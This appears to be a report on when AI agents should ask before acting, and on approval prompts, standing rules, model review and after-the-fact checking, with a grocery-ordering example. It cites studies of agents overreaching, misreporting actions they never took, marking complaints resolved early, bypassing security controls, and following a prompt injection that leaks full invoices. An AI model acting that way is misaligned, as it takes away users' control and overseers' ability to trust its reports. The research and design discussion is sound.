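An agent can also search for the answer itself before asking a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) calculates how many failed searches the agent should accept first. In one example, the agent asks immediately if the penalty for asking is at most 1.5 units, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. So even when the penalty is very high, asking becomes worthwhile if the agent keeps failing to find the answer.

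In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) limited agents to one to three questions per task. They tested eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks, in which a simulated user revealed preferences only when asked. They also measured the attention each question required, counting one unit per question, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable. For example, an agent can avoid asking a customer to confirm their only order, but it needs to ask before choosing a replacement product because only the customer can approve one. When people compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions, their judgment of which took more effort matched this measure 75% of the time.

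The table shows average results on a scale of 0 to 100. The budget rows combine limits of one, two and three questions.

| Method | Task success | Attention cost | Value of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 49.4 | 29.5 | 63.5 |
| Instruction to ask sparingly | 47.0 | 24.9 | 65.7 |
| Dong and colleagues' method, adapted | 47.4 | 30.7 | 58.6 |
| Question budget | 44.7 | 13.7 | 69.4 |
| Budget plus a check of each question | 43.9 | 12.0 | 71.7 |

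The budget cut the attention agents required from users by more than half, while agents kept about nine-tenths of their success. Telling agents to ask sparingly had a much smaller effect. In the last method, the model checks each question against its memory of the user's earlier answers and the facts it has found, and blocks any that these already answer. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much success per unit of attention as any other model. Models that asked more often didn't necessarily gain more.

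Whether a drop of about five points in the success rate is worthwhile depends on the task. Maya would probably accept it for yoghurt but not for allergies. The measure also gives the same penalty to a first question as to a fifth, and a simulated user doesn't get tired, so the study can't show how quickly real people lose patience. The budget is a crude but useful substitute for that information.

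Horvitz's rule also makes an agent more willing to act without asking when its questions have tired the user. Suppose the agent has already asked Maya several things this evening, and the penalty for another question is now 6 instead of 2. For an order she can't cancel, the upper threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.85. At 0.86, the rule now has the agent place the order without asking, although the order is as risky as before. The arithmetic is correct, but the agent has gained authority by wearing out her patience. An agent that asks too much should improve its questions before it starts acting without asking.

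The burden of answering questions also limits how many decisions an agent can ask about separately. If Maya's basket holds 30 items and each question reduces the order's value to her by 2, asking about every item reduces it by 60, when the order is worth only 10. One question about the whole basket is much less of a burden, provided it is easy to answer. Zhang and colleagues' measure penalises a message that bundles several questions, so the agent should ask only about the items in doubt.

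### Asking first, acting first and trust

Horvitz's rule treats each order as a separate event, but the way an agent handles this week's order affects whether Maya lets it place the next one. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, published in September, build their approach on three principles, which they want designers to consider together:

- **Task capability:** the agent notices what the user needs and does the work correctly.
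- **Temporal allocation:** it does the work when computing power is free and has it ready when the user needs it.
- **Trust:** it keeps the user's confidence and goes only as far as the user wants.

An agent can prepare something without showing it, suggest it for approval, or carry it out. How far it should go depends on the person and the task, and can change with experience. A programmer might let an agent edit test code freely, then start checking its edits after it makes several mistakes.

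To test agents on all three principles, Oh and colleagues built Proactivity-Gym, a simulation with ten scenarios that each last seven to ten simulated days. In one scenario, a shopper called Jordan asks whether a monitor really costs £150. A good agent notices that Jordan also needs a £10 cable, plans to buy both for £160, and checks the stock the next morning. The scenario has three versions of Jordan, who differ in what the agent may do without asking. One wants to give approval before the agent even saves a plan, another allows the plan but wants to approve the purchase, and the third has already authorised the £160.

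The researchers tested 23 combinations of nine models and different harnesses. Claude Opus 5 scored highest for work quality, at 65 out of 100, but matched the user's preferred depth only 52% of the time. The other models did so 39% to 51% of the time. When two tasks competed, Claude Opus 5 chose the urgent one and explicitly postponed the other in 52% of cases, while every other model averaged below 20%. These runs had the models' extended reasoning switched off. Turning it up for GPT-5.6 Sol improved its work but did little to improve how well it matched the user's wishes.

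Many of the failures came from agents doing too little. When a user had delegated an action, the agents didn't make a valid attempt to carry it out in 77% of cases (46% for Claude Opus 5). In this test, an agent with permission to place an order would often have left the user without one.

Oh and colleagues then asked 30 people to read accounts of an agent's week and rate their trust in the agent after Days 2, 4 and 7. In one account, a student tells the agent to get confirmation before adding any review session to the calendar. On Day 2 the agent asks and then adds the session. On Day 4 it adds a correct session in a free slot and reports this afterwards, so the only difference from Day 2 is that it didn't ask first.

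Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when the agent acted but the user had wanted it to ask first, or asked when the user had wanted it to act. When the agent went back to doing what the user wanted, trust rose by only 1.27 points. In an account where the agent got it right, then wrong, then right again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the final action as highly appropriate. Consistently good behaviour raised trust by 0.17 points between ratings, partly because trust was already high.

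Needless questions also damaged trust. One participant wrote of an agent that had been told not to seek approval, "I stopped trusting it after it asked the user again twice." But people were more forgiving of agents that asked too often than of agents that acted when they should have asked. When the user had required approval, people chose slightly incomplete work at the right depth over flawless work at the wrong depth in 68% of comparisons. When the user had delegated everything, they did so in only 15%.

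This study doesn't show whether asking or acting is the better starting point, because the user in each account had already said which they wanted. Participants also spent about an hour or less reading the accounts, rather than a week using an agent. Most were students, and all knew the technology well. Over weeks of actual use, trust might recover further, or losing real money might damage it more. The results do suggest that breaking an explicit instruction reduces trust even when the outcome is good.

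The rule can include this loss of trust. Suppose Maya has asked the agent to check with her before ordering. Even if the agent is certain that she wants the groceries, asking is worth 8, and ordering without asking is worth 10 minus the value of the trust she loses. If she values that trust at more than 2, the agent should ask every time. Once she tells it to stop asking, each needless question reduces her trust instead, so the agent has more reason to act without asking.

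Language models are poor judges of this harm. When models rated the agents' trustworthiness in Proactivity-Gym, they mostly rewarded good work and paid little attention to whether the agents had asked when they should. A developer who uses a model to test an agent could therefore miss the behaviour that most annoys its users.

Timing also mattered to the participants. They accepted correct work in only 27% of responses if it competed with what the user was already doing, but they accepted overnight work in 98%, even if it needed fixing in the morning. Maya's agent can therefore find substitutes while she is busy and show them to her later.

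### What people say they would hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, November 2026) reports a survey of a broader group, 289 American adults, who responded between April and July, before Muse was available. The survey had 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, and each person judged one from each area. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

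| Area | Average, 0–4 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | Booking flights and hotels |
| Communication | 2.37 | Scheduling appointments |
| Learning | 2.26 | Practising a language |
| Household | 2.09 | Finding recipes |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | Cancelling unused subscriptions |
| Work | 1.96 | Reviewing job applicants |
| Physical health | 1.95 | Tracking medication |
| Creative work | 1.93 | Writing a story |
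| Mental health | 1.51 | Keeping a journal |

Across all areas, 15% of responses gave the AI the entire task, 16% gave it nothing, and the rest fell in between. Opinions were more sharply divided on personal finance, where a halfway default would suit neither the 17% who wanted to hand over everything (the third-highest share of any area) nor the nearly 19% who wanted to hand over nothing (the second-highest).

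People wanted more automation when they trusted the AI with the task, had used AI for it before, or expected to save money. They wanted less when they thought handing the task over would make life less fulfilling. Worries about privacy varied widely between areas, but they didn't predict how much people would delegate once the researchers accounted for trust and the other factors.

People who wanted at least some automation also described how the AI should do the task. In two-thirds of the usable answers, they wanted it to help or work alongside them. In just under half, they wanted it to carry out the task, and about a quarter included both. One person wanted an agent to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Another wanted it to find an appointment time but get their approval before confirming it. Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy, in which the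 AI does much of the work and the person keeps the final say on important decisions.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the quotations suggest. Only 8.8% of the answers explicitly asked to keep review, approval or a veto. The question was open, so many others may have wanted the final say without mentioning it, or may have implied it by asking the AI to "help". People who rejected automation entirely never saw the question, and they presumably want even more control. The survey shows convincingly that people want to share tasks with AI, but it can't show how many would insist on approving the result.

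### Where people and the rule disagree

The wish to approve "major changes" fits Horvitz's rule well. A major change is usually one where a mistake would do a lot of harm, so under the rule an agent must be more confident before making it without asking. Under either approach, an agent would collect flight options silently but ask before buying a non-refundable ticket.

The survey's broad areas are less useful for deciding when to ask. Travel scored highest, but it includes both making a packing list, where a mistake does little harm, and booking flights, where one could cost hundreds of dollars. Its high average therefore doesn't show that people would want an agent to buy tickets without asking. The survey can't reliably compare individual tasks either, because fewer than 60 people on average judged each one.

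The clearest disagreement is over actions that are easy to undo. If Maya can cancel an appointment for free, a wrong booking does little harm, so the agent should book it once it is fairly sure of the time. The respondent who wanted to approve every appointment would object. That person may consider a mistake more serious, since cancelling takes effort and can be embarrassing. Or they may want to decide for themselves what goes into their calendar, even if the agent would choose the same time. The rule can treat that wish as a reason to ask first, but the agent can't discover it from how often the person accepts its choices.

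The rule also assumes that people care only about getting the result. For some tasks they value doing the work themselves, which is probably one reason mental health and creative work came out lowest. Even an agent that could predict exactly what Maya would write in her journal shouldn't write it for her if writing is how she sorts out her thoughts.

Stated wishes have their own weakness, because the survey respondents who wanted an agent to ask for approval didn't have to answer its requests and hadn't yet seen it make mistakes. After ten weeks of identical grocery orders, Maya may find a confirmation request tiresome that she would have insisted on in the first week, and she may no longer read it.

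A sensible agent would therefore start with what Maya says she wants, and use the rule to suggest changes. After several correct orders, it could point out that she can cancel until Friday evening, and offer to stop asking before it orders. If she agrees, it should still ask when the basket is unusual or the cancellation period is too short for her to notice a mistake. It should leave her the tasks she enjoys, such as choosing the birthday cake, even when it is almost certain which cake she would pick.

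## Do approval prompts and standing rules keep users in control?

If Maya no longer reads the confirmation requests, she still has the final say, but it doesn't protect her. A test of whether a permission system works therefore has to cover how people use it as well as the choices it offers them.

### Three ways to give permission

In the simplest design, the agent shows an approval prompt before every action. Maya sees every action, including dozens she would never refuse, such as looking up the price of milk.

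In model review, another AI model makes most of these decisions. It compares each proposed action with the user's request, allows the acceptable ones, and blocks the doubtful ones or passes them to the user.

With standing rules, the user decides in advance what the agent may do. Maya might allow it to change her calendar, require it to ask before spending money, and forbid it to delete anything. Software outside the model has to enforce these rules, because a model can fail to follow an instruction in a chat.

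Most products mix these designs. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products in April. Of these, 16 let users limit what the agent could reach, 15 asked for approval during the work, and 14 let users write rules. None relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Muse combines all three designs. According to Axios, a separate system called Sentinel allows each action, blocks it or sends it to the user, who can also set permissions in advance. Meta's executives said that people asked to approve every small action may start approving by reflex, so Muse asks only about the more sensitive ones.

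A reviewing model needs protection from the agent it reviews. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, does this. The reviewing model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the files and web pages the agent has opened, which might contain a prompt injection. A fast check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one reconsiders those. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the fast check alone flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, while the two together blocked 0.4% of them. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. It turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

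Users can't always tell which design they have. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode requested approval for every action that needed permission, and they found no way to grant it in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail freely. Under Claude's "Needs approval" setting, Claude sometimes approved actions itself, including creating an email draft. The only way to prevent this was to remove Claude's access to the tool. A draft does little harm, but Maya would reasonably assume that the setting required her own approval.

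### A day with seven unrequested actions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared the three designs in August 2026. Each of the 113 participants, who were people in the United States working outside the software industry or not working, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving an inbox, a calendar and a trip to the airport. The day's goals required 11 actions, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The session, including the questionnaires, took about 11 minutes on average.

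Everyone first answered eight questions about what an assistant should do automatically, ask about, or never do. They then used one of three systems:

- **Per-action approval (34 people):** they allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- **Model review (44 people):** Claude Sonnet 5 had judged each action beforehand. It allowed eight and passed ten to the user, including all seven overreach actions.
- **Standing rules (35 people):** they chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five actions, such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

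All the prompts described the action in the same plain words and gave the recipient, the amount or the data involved.

| Average result | Per-action approval | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time on permissions, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People with standing rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for the order and type of action, Yan estimated that their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than under per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than under model review (3.2 to 25.8). This means at least one more overreach action got through per person in a single day. Required actions went ahead 94% of the time under per-action approval and 97% under model review, so those groups didn't block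 more overreach simply by refusing everything.

Standing rules led to about seven fewer prompts than per-action approval, but the difference in total time was small enough to be due to chance. The rules might save more time over several weeks, since people would set them only once.

People also rated their sense of control as high under all three designs, and the ratings didn't differ reliably. Yet the group with standing rules had let through about one and a half times as much overreach as the group that approved every action. A company therefore can't show that its permission system works by asking users whether they feel in control.

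The study has several weaknesses. It has a single author and used a scripted simulation in which nobody could lose money or data. Yan assigned the first participants to groups at random but later recruited extra people only for the standing-rules group, and these recruits may have differed from the other participants. Excluding them made the gaps slightly larger, at 25 and 19 points, but left only 16 people in the standing-rules group. Making several comparisons also raises the odds of finding a difference by chance. After Yan corrected for this, the gap with per-action approval remained statistically significant, but the gap with model review didn't.

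### Why did the rules protect people less?

In Yan's records, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 people chose it for all four categories. An "ask" rule only defers the decision. The participants faced 245 overreach actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31, their "allow" rules let 15 run, and their "ask" rules turned the other 199 into prompts. They approved 133 of those prompts, and these approvals account for most of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

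People with per-action approval also decided at the last moment but refused far more often, so putting off the decision doesn't by itself explain the result. The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when prompted.

| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
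| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

If the people with standing rules had approved each action as rarely as those with per-action approval, they would have blocked about 61% of overreach, slightly more than per-action approval did. The problem was therefore how they answered the prompts.

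Tiredness is unlikely to explain why more overreach ran under standing rules in Yan's data, since people with those rules answered far fewer prompts than people asked to approve each action. Who saw the prompts may explain some of the difference. Someone who strongly objected to an agent reading private messages could choose "never" and avoid that prompt, which left more willing people to answer it. But even if every automatic block counts as a refusal, 60% of the overreach still ran under standing rules, compared with 40% under per-action approval.

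The categories were also broad. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the ride to the airport as well as the lounge pass, which is a good reason to choose "ask". But the breadth of the categories can't be the whole explanation either. Both actions that involved private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked only overreach in that category, yet only 10 of the 35 people chose it. They didn't know which actions would come up when they set the rule, so keeping the choice open was understandable.

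People may also approve because a prompt they asked for seems already vetted. If Maya tells her agent to ask before it spends money, and it then asks about a delivery membership, she may take its obedience as a sign that the membership is fine. Or she may feel that she was careful enough when she wrote the rule. This is conjecture, because Yan didn't ask people why they approved. A simple experiment could test it by showing all participants the same prompts but telling only half of them that their own rule had triggered the prompts.

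Some of the approvals were probably sensible. Phoning the airport went beyond the assigned task, but a traveller may well be glad of the offer, and the agent has permission once she agrees. Others are harder to defend, because people approved 24 of the 56 prompts for kinds of action they had earlier said an assistant should never take. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or they may have approved without much thought.

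### Rules that settle a decision

Yan suggests that an interface should show examples of the prompts an "ask" rule will produce and estimate how many to expect. It could also help people write narrower rules. If Maya keeps approving messages to her sister, the agent could offer to allow those and continue to ask about new recipients. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) presents ConLeash, a similar system that reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and its inputs.

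The rule "ask before spending money" is too broad for Maya. She could instead allow up to $180 a week at her usual shop, forbid memberships and subscriptions, and have the agent ask about everything else. The agent could then place the normal order without a prompt, and she couldn't accidentally approve a membership on a busy evening.

A rule against subscriptions works only if the software can recognise a subscription. Yan built a program that used a language model to sort tools into categories, such as spending and deleting, based on their developers' descriptions. In a simulation with "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. When the program sent uncertain cases to the user, the share it failed to stop fell to 11%, but unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%. The user study avoided this problem by fixing the category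 of every action in advance, so rules in a real product might protect people even less than they did in the study.

### What a high approval rate proves

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. The company concludes that users suffer from approval fatigue, meaning they pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows. It adds that the problem appeared within weeks.

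The 93% figure by itself doesn't prove this, because a high approval rate could mean that the user is careless or that the agent is usually right. Suppose Maya's agent makes 100 requests and 95 are for things she wants. She would approve 95% if she read every request carefully and 100% if she approved them all without reading, and those rates are almost the same. To tell whether users are reviewing requests carefully, researchers need to know how often they refuse the ones they should refuse.

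In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported an even higher approval rate of 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them for approval, but this difference isn't proof of inattention either, because a single command is often routine and a plan contains many choices to disagree with.

The same article reports stronger evidence from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task without telling them what it was measuring. At one point in each session, a prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas the reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits fatigue, but people who click through quickly also reach their fiftieth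 prompt sooner, so part of the drop may come from differences between the testers.

Anthropic ran this test on its own product while it was making model review the default, so an independent repetition would be useful. The testers also risked little, because they weren't working on their own projects. Yan's participants blocked 60% of overreach when asked to approve each action, perhaps because the prompts used everyday language and supervising the agent was their only task. People who get prompts from a personal agent are usually doing something else, as Anthropic's testers were.

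Model review also makes mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. These cases are closer to overreach than the obviously dangerous commands are. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a programmer's request to "clean up" some work doesn't give permission to overwrite its history, just as Maya's request to "sort out delivery" doesn't authorise a $79 membership. Anthropic therefore recommends model review for people who would otherwise skip the prompts, but not as a replacement for careful human review when the stakes are high.

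The choice between human and model review will soon matter to people who have never written a program. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that model review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. Yan's results show that the effect of model review depends on what happens to a doubtful action. The model in that study referred every instance of overreach to the user, and people approved 46% of them. Claude's system blocks such actions first, so a hurried user has fewer chances to approve them.

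Users can also supervise an agent by watching it work and stepping in when it goes wrong, as experienced Claude Code users do. Anthropic found that they let the agent act without approval about twice as often as new users did, but also interrupted it more often. Supervising this way requires someone who is present and can recognise a mistake, so it works poorly for an order that runs while Maya is out.

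### How software practitioners decide

People who use coding agents every day have had the most practice with approval prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August, then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and about a fifth said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because people don't like to admit this. One interviewee said that reading every request defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

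They did pay somewhat more attention when the risk was higher. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to change or delete something or to gain greater access to the computer, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to let an agent read than write. But 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 59% said the same of email and other personal information. Personal agents depend on this access. These answers concern coding tools, which seldom need someone's email, but they suggest that people who have experience with agents are still wary of giving them access to everything.

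Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, because people may approve out of fatigue or to meet a deadline. This limits Yan's idea of suggesting narrower rules. Ten approvals in a row are a good reason for the agent to offer Maya a rule, but she should have to confirm it, ideally when she isn't in a hurry.

A refusal can be unclear too. One interviewee turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and took a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach still respected the refusals. If Maya refuses to buy a $9 carton of milk, she may mean that the agent should find a cheaper one or that she doesn't want milk this week. A prompt could offer both answers, such as "not this one" and "leave it out".

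Agents also did more than users wanted without exceeding their permissions. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it changed others too. Similarly, an agent can stay within a spending limit and still buy something the user didn't want.

These accounts are self-reported, and people who volunteer for such a study may have stronger opinions about permissions than most. Most users of a personal agent also can't read a command and work out what it will do, as these participants can, so they depend much more on how the prompt describes the action.

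### What belongs in a prompt

Suppose Maya's agent tries to buy the delivery membership. A prompt that reads "Allow checkout to continue?" leaves her to find out what she would be buying. A better one might read: "Join Hill Market Plus for $79 a year? It renews automatically. You didn't ask for this membership. It would remove the $6 fee on today's order. You can get a full refund if you cancel within 14 days."

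This version shows her the consequence, the recipient, the amount, how easily she can undo the purchase, and how it relates to her request. She can also work out that the membership pays for itself only after 14 orders.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for such prompts in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They studied actions that look harmless unless the user knows what came before. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A prompt injection leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the approval prompt gives no sign that anything is wrong.

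Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions. They used one of four prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
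| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of arranging them around the consequence is less certain. The adjusted difference was a reduction of 7.9 points, but its 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Hossain and colleagues didn't register their analysis in advance and tested each prompt with only 20 users. The consequence statement also made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each of the two most detailed prompts.

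The experiment may help explain Yan's results. Yan's prompts gave the recipient, amount or data in plain language but didn't show whether the action was part of the assigned task, so people had to rely on memory. Restating the original request beside the action would be easy to add, and Hossain and colleagues' results suggest it could help. However, they tested it together with a full log, so their results don't show how much of the benefit came from the restatement.

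The case for telling users whether an action can be undone is more indirect. Salerno and colleagues recommend it because their participants cared about being able to undo actions. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) reports that students trusted an agent less and wanted more confirmation when an action seemed irreversible or visible to other people. A high-stakes task without those features didn't have the same effect, but the tasks differed in several ways, so the study can't separate the causes. Neither study tested whether a line such as "full refund within 14 days" leads to better decisions. It might even make people too relaxed about approving a purchase that they then forget to cancel.

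It also matters who writes the prompt, because an agent that has misunderstood a task or followed a prompt injection may describe its own action misleadingly. Hossain and colleagues instead based their prompts on a separate record of what the agent had done. In a test, the software that checks this record detected 89% of 120 violations. The user would see nothing unusual in the prompts for the other 11%, and a clear, well-organised prompt might make her more confident that all was well. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a clearer display helped people find errors faster, but it raised their confidence most when they wrongly accepted a bad result.

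A good prompt can still come too late, because an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. If Maya's agent has picked the wrong week for a dinner party, she would rather find out before it fills a shopping basket for eight guests. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirming at intermediate steps cut task completion time by 13.5% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it.

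Decisions took twice as long with the detailed consequence statement as with the short description, and people rated the work as much more demanding (43 instead of 27 on a 100-point scale). At that speed, Yan's participants with standing rules would spend about six minutes a day on the 11 prompts they received. Maya might spend half a minute deciding on a $79 membership, but she won't do that for every yoghurt purchase.

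## How can users check recurring work they no longer watch?

If Maya lets her agent buy yoghurt without asking, she can only check the purchase afterwards, which is easy for a single order. But a recurring task can repeat the same mistake every week. Her instruction can also go out of date, as it did when her child left for college and the packed lunches kept coming. Each order that arrives as expected also gives her less reason to check the next one.

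### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent does a task every day and has a 1% chance of getting it wrong each time, independently of the other days. The chance of at least one error in a year is

$$1 - 0.99^{365} \approx 0.97$$

and the average is between three and four errors. With the same error rate, Maya's weekly order has about a 41% chance of going wrong at least once in a year.

But many faults aren't independent. An outdated note in the preference profile spoils every order until someone corrects it. Suppose Maya checks one run in ten, chosen at random, and always recognises the fault when she sees it. On average she finds it at the tenth faulty run ($1/0.1 = 10$), which for a weekly order means more than two months of unwanted lunches. The chance that she still hasn't found it after 20 faulty runs is about one in eight ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$).

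She would do better to check every tenth run on a fixed schedule, which finds a persistent fault after 5.5 runs on average and always within ten. Random checks are useful against someone who might behave well only when an inspection is due, but an outdated note is there whenever she looks. Both schedules miss most isolated errors, since nine out of ten fall in weeks she doesn't check.

These figures also assume that Maya recognises the fault whenever she checks a faulty run. If she recognises it only 40% of the time, the average under random checking rises from 10 faulty runs to 25. If she doesn't know what to look for, she may never find it.

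### Why people stop looking

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of this problem, deals mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to watch the automation. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Plants tried to hold operators' attention by having them keep a log, but she observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

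Bainbridge also warned that automation can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. As food prices rise, Maya's agent could stay under $180 by switching to cheaper brands and smaller packs. The total would look normal every week while the family got less food. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. By that standard, the agent should tell Maya when her usual groceries no longer fit the budget.

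This drop in checking is usually called complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that it occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. People who delegate to a personal agent are nearly always in that position, since they delegate so they can do something else.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people check an AI agent's work. Thirty-six people used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed a test in two others. In the remaining two, it contained an error that the supplied tests didn't catch, although the researchers had warned all participants that those tests covered only the basics.

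Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. When they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the required test, but often the checks couldn't have revealed the error. One program added up a customer's charges and ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Similarly, Maya couldn't learn anything about the lunches from the total of her weekly grocery order, and would have to ask who was going to eat them.

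Visible failures made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence. The share of hidden errors participants fixed rose from 28% to 51% after they saw their results halfway through, but everyone received this feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The experiment also took place in one session, so it can't show how attention changes over months of successful grocery orders.

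### Failures that users struggle to notice

In *Babysitting AI Agents* (October 2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for delegation failures, in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user didn't expect. They excluded cases where the agent just couldn't solve a problem. The researchers drew up categories from a sample of posts, used a language model to suggest any they had missed, and then had a model sort the whole collection. The model identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, which fall into 23 categories and seven groups.

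| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Keeps running long after it has stopped making progress |
| Not following instructions or plans | 26.8% | Departs from a plan the user approved |
| Misreporting | 17.3% | Reports an action it never took |
| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | Takes a serious step without asking |
| Poor social conduct | 6.8% | Sounds more certain than it should |
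| Exposing information | 2.5% | Shows one customer's booking to another person |
| Gaming the goal | 1.9% | Marks complaints as resolved before customers agree |

The shares reflect what people post about, mainly in coding communities, rather than how often each failure happens. Two of the researchers labelled 95 posts by hand and found that the model had been right about nearly all the failures it flagged, but had missed about a third of the failures they found. Failure to adapt to changed circumstances, as with the packed lunches, made up 0.5% of the total. It is probably more common in recurring tasks, because a coding session rarely lasts long enough for the user's circumstances to change.

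Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users, who each read scenarios for five of the 23 categories. The failures they rated most serious were generally those they thought hardest to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61, where −1 would mean the two orders were exactly reversed). These included bypassing a security control, taking a serious step without permission, and reporting work that the agent hadn't done. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and some may have rated a failure as serious because it was hard to notice. The survey also misses failures that nobody noticed. Only one person in 14 reported that an agent had exposed their information, which may mean that this rarely happens or that people seldom find out when it does.

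People also forget the failures they do notice. Before reading any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific failure. Excessive flattery was familiar to 81% of those who rated it, yet nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Asking Maya whether her agent has made any mistakes lately will therefore reveal little. An app would do better to show her particular purchases and ask about those.

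People can regret handing over a task even when the agent succeeds. For *Assistant or Actor?*, published in July, Shiva Pochampally and colleagues had 20 computer science students do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw. The students' average trust was between 3.8 and 3.95 out of 5 for finding a payment deadline, comparing internships, planning a schedule and checking an assignment, but only 3.1 for emailing a professor. Their wish for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65 for the email and at most 2.85 for the other tasks.

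OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the students, and all 20 named this as the riskiest part of the task. One had told the agent to send the message once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review. The researchers call it delegation regret when people accept that the agent did the work competently but regret that it acted without their authorisation. The email also received the lowest rating for success, so its quality may account for some of the distrust. All the students did the tasks in the same order, which could also have affected the ratings.

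Their reaction makes sense, because checking afterwards does little to fix a message that someone else has already read. If Maya's agent turns down an invitation she wanted to accept, her friend may learn of the mistake before she does. A notice afterwards would have been enough, however, for eight students who were surprised to find that the agent had saved a schedule to their folder without telling them.

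### Six ways to check afterwards

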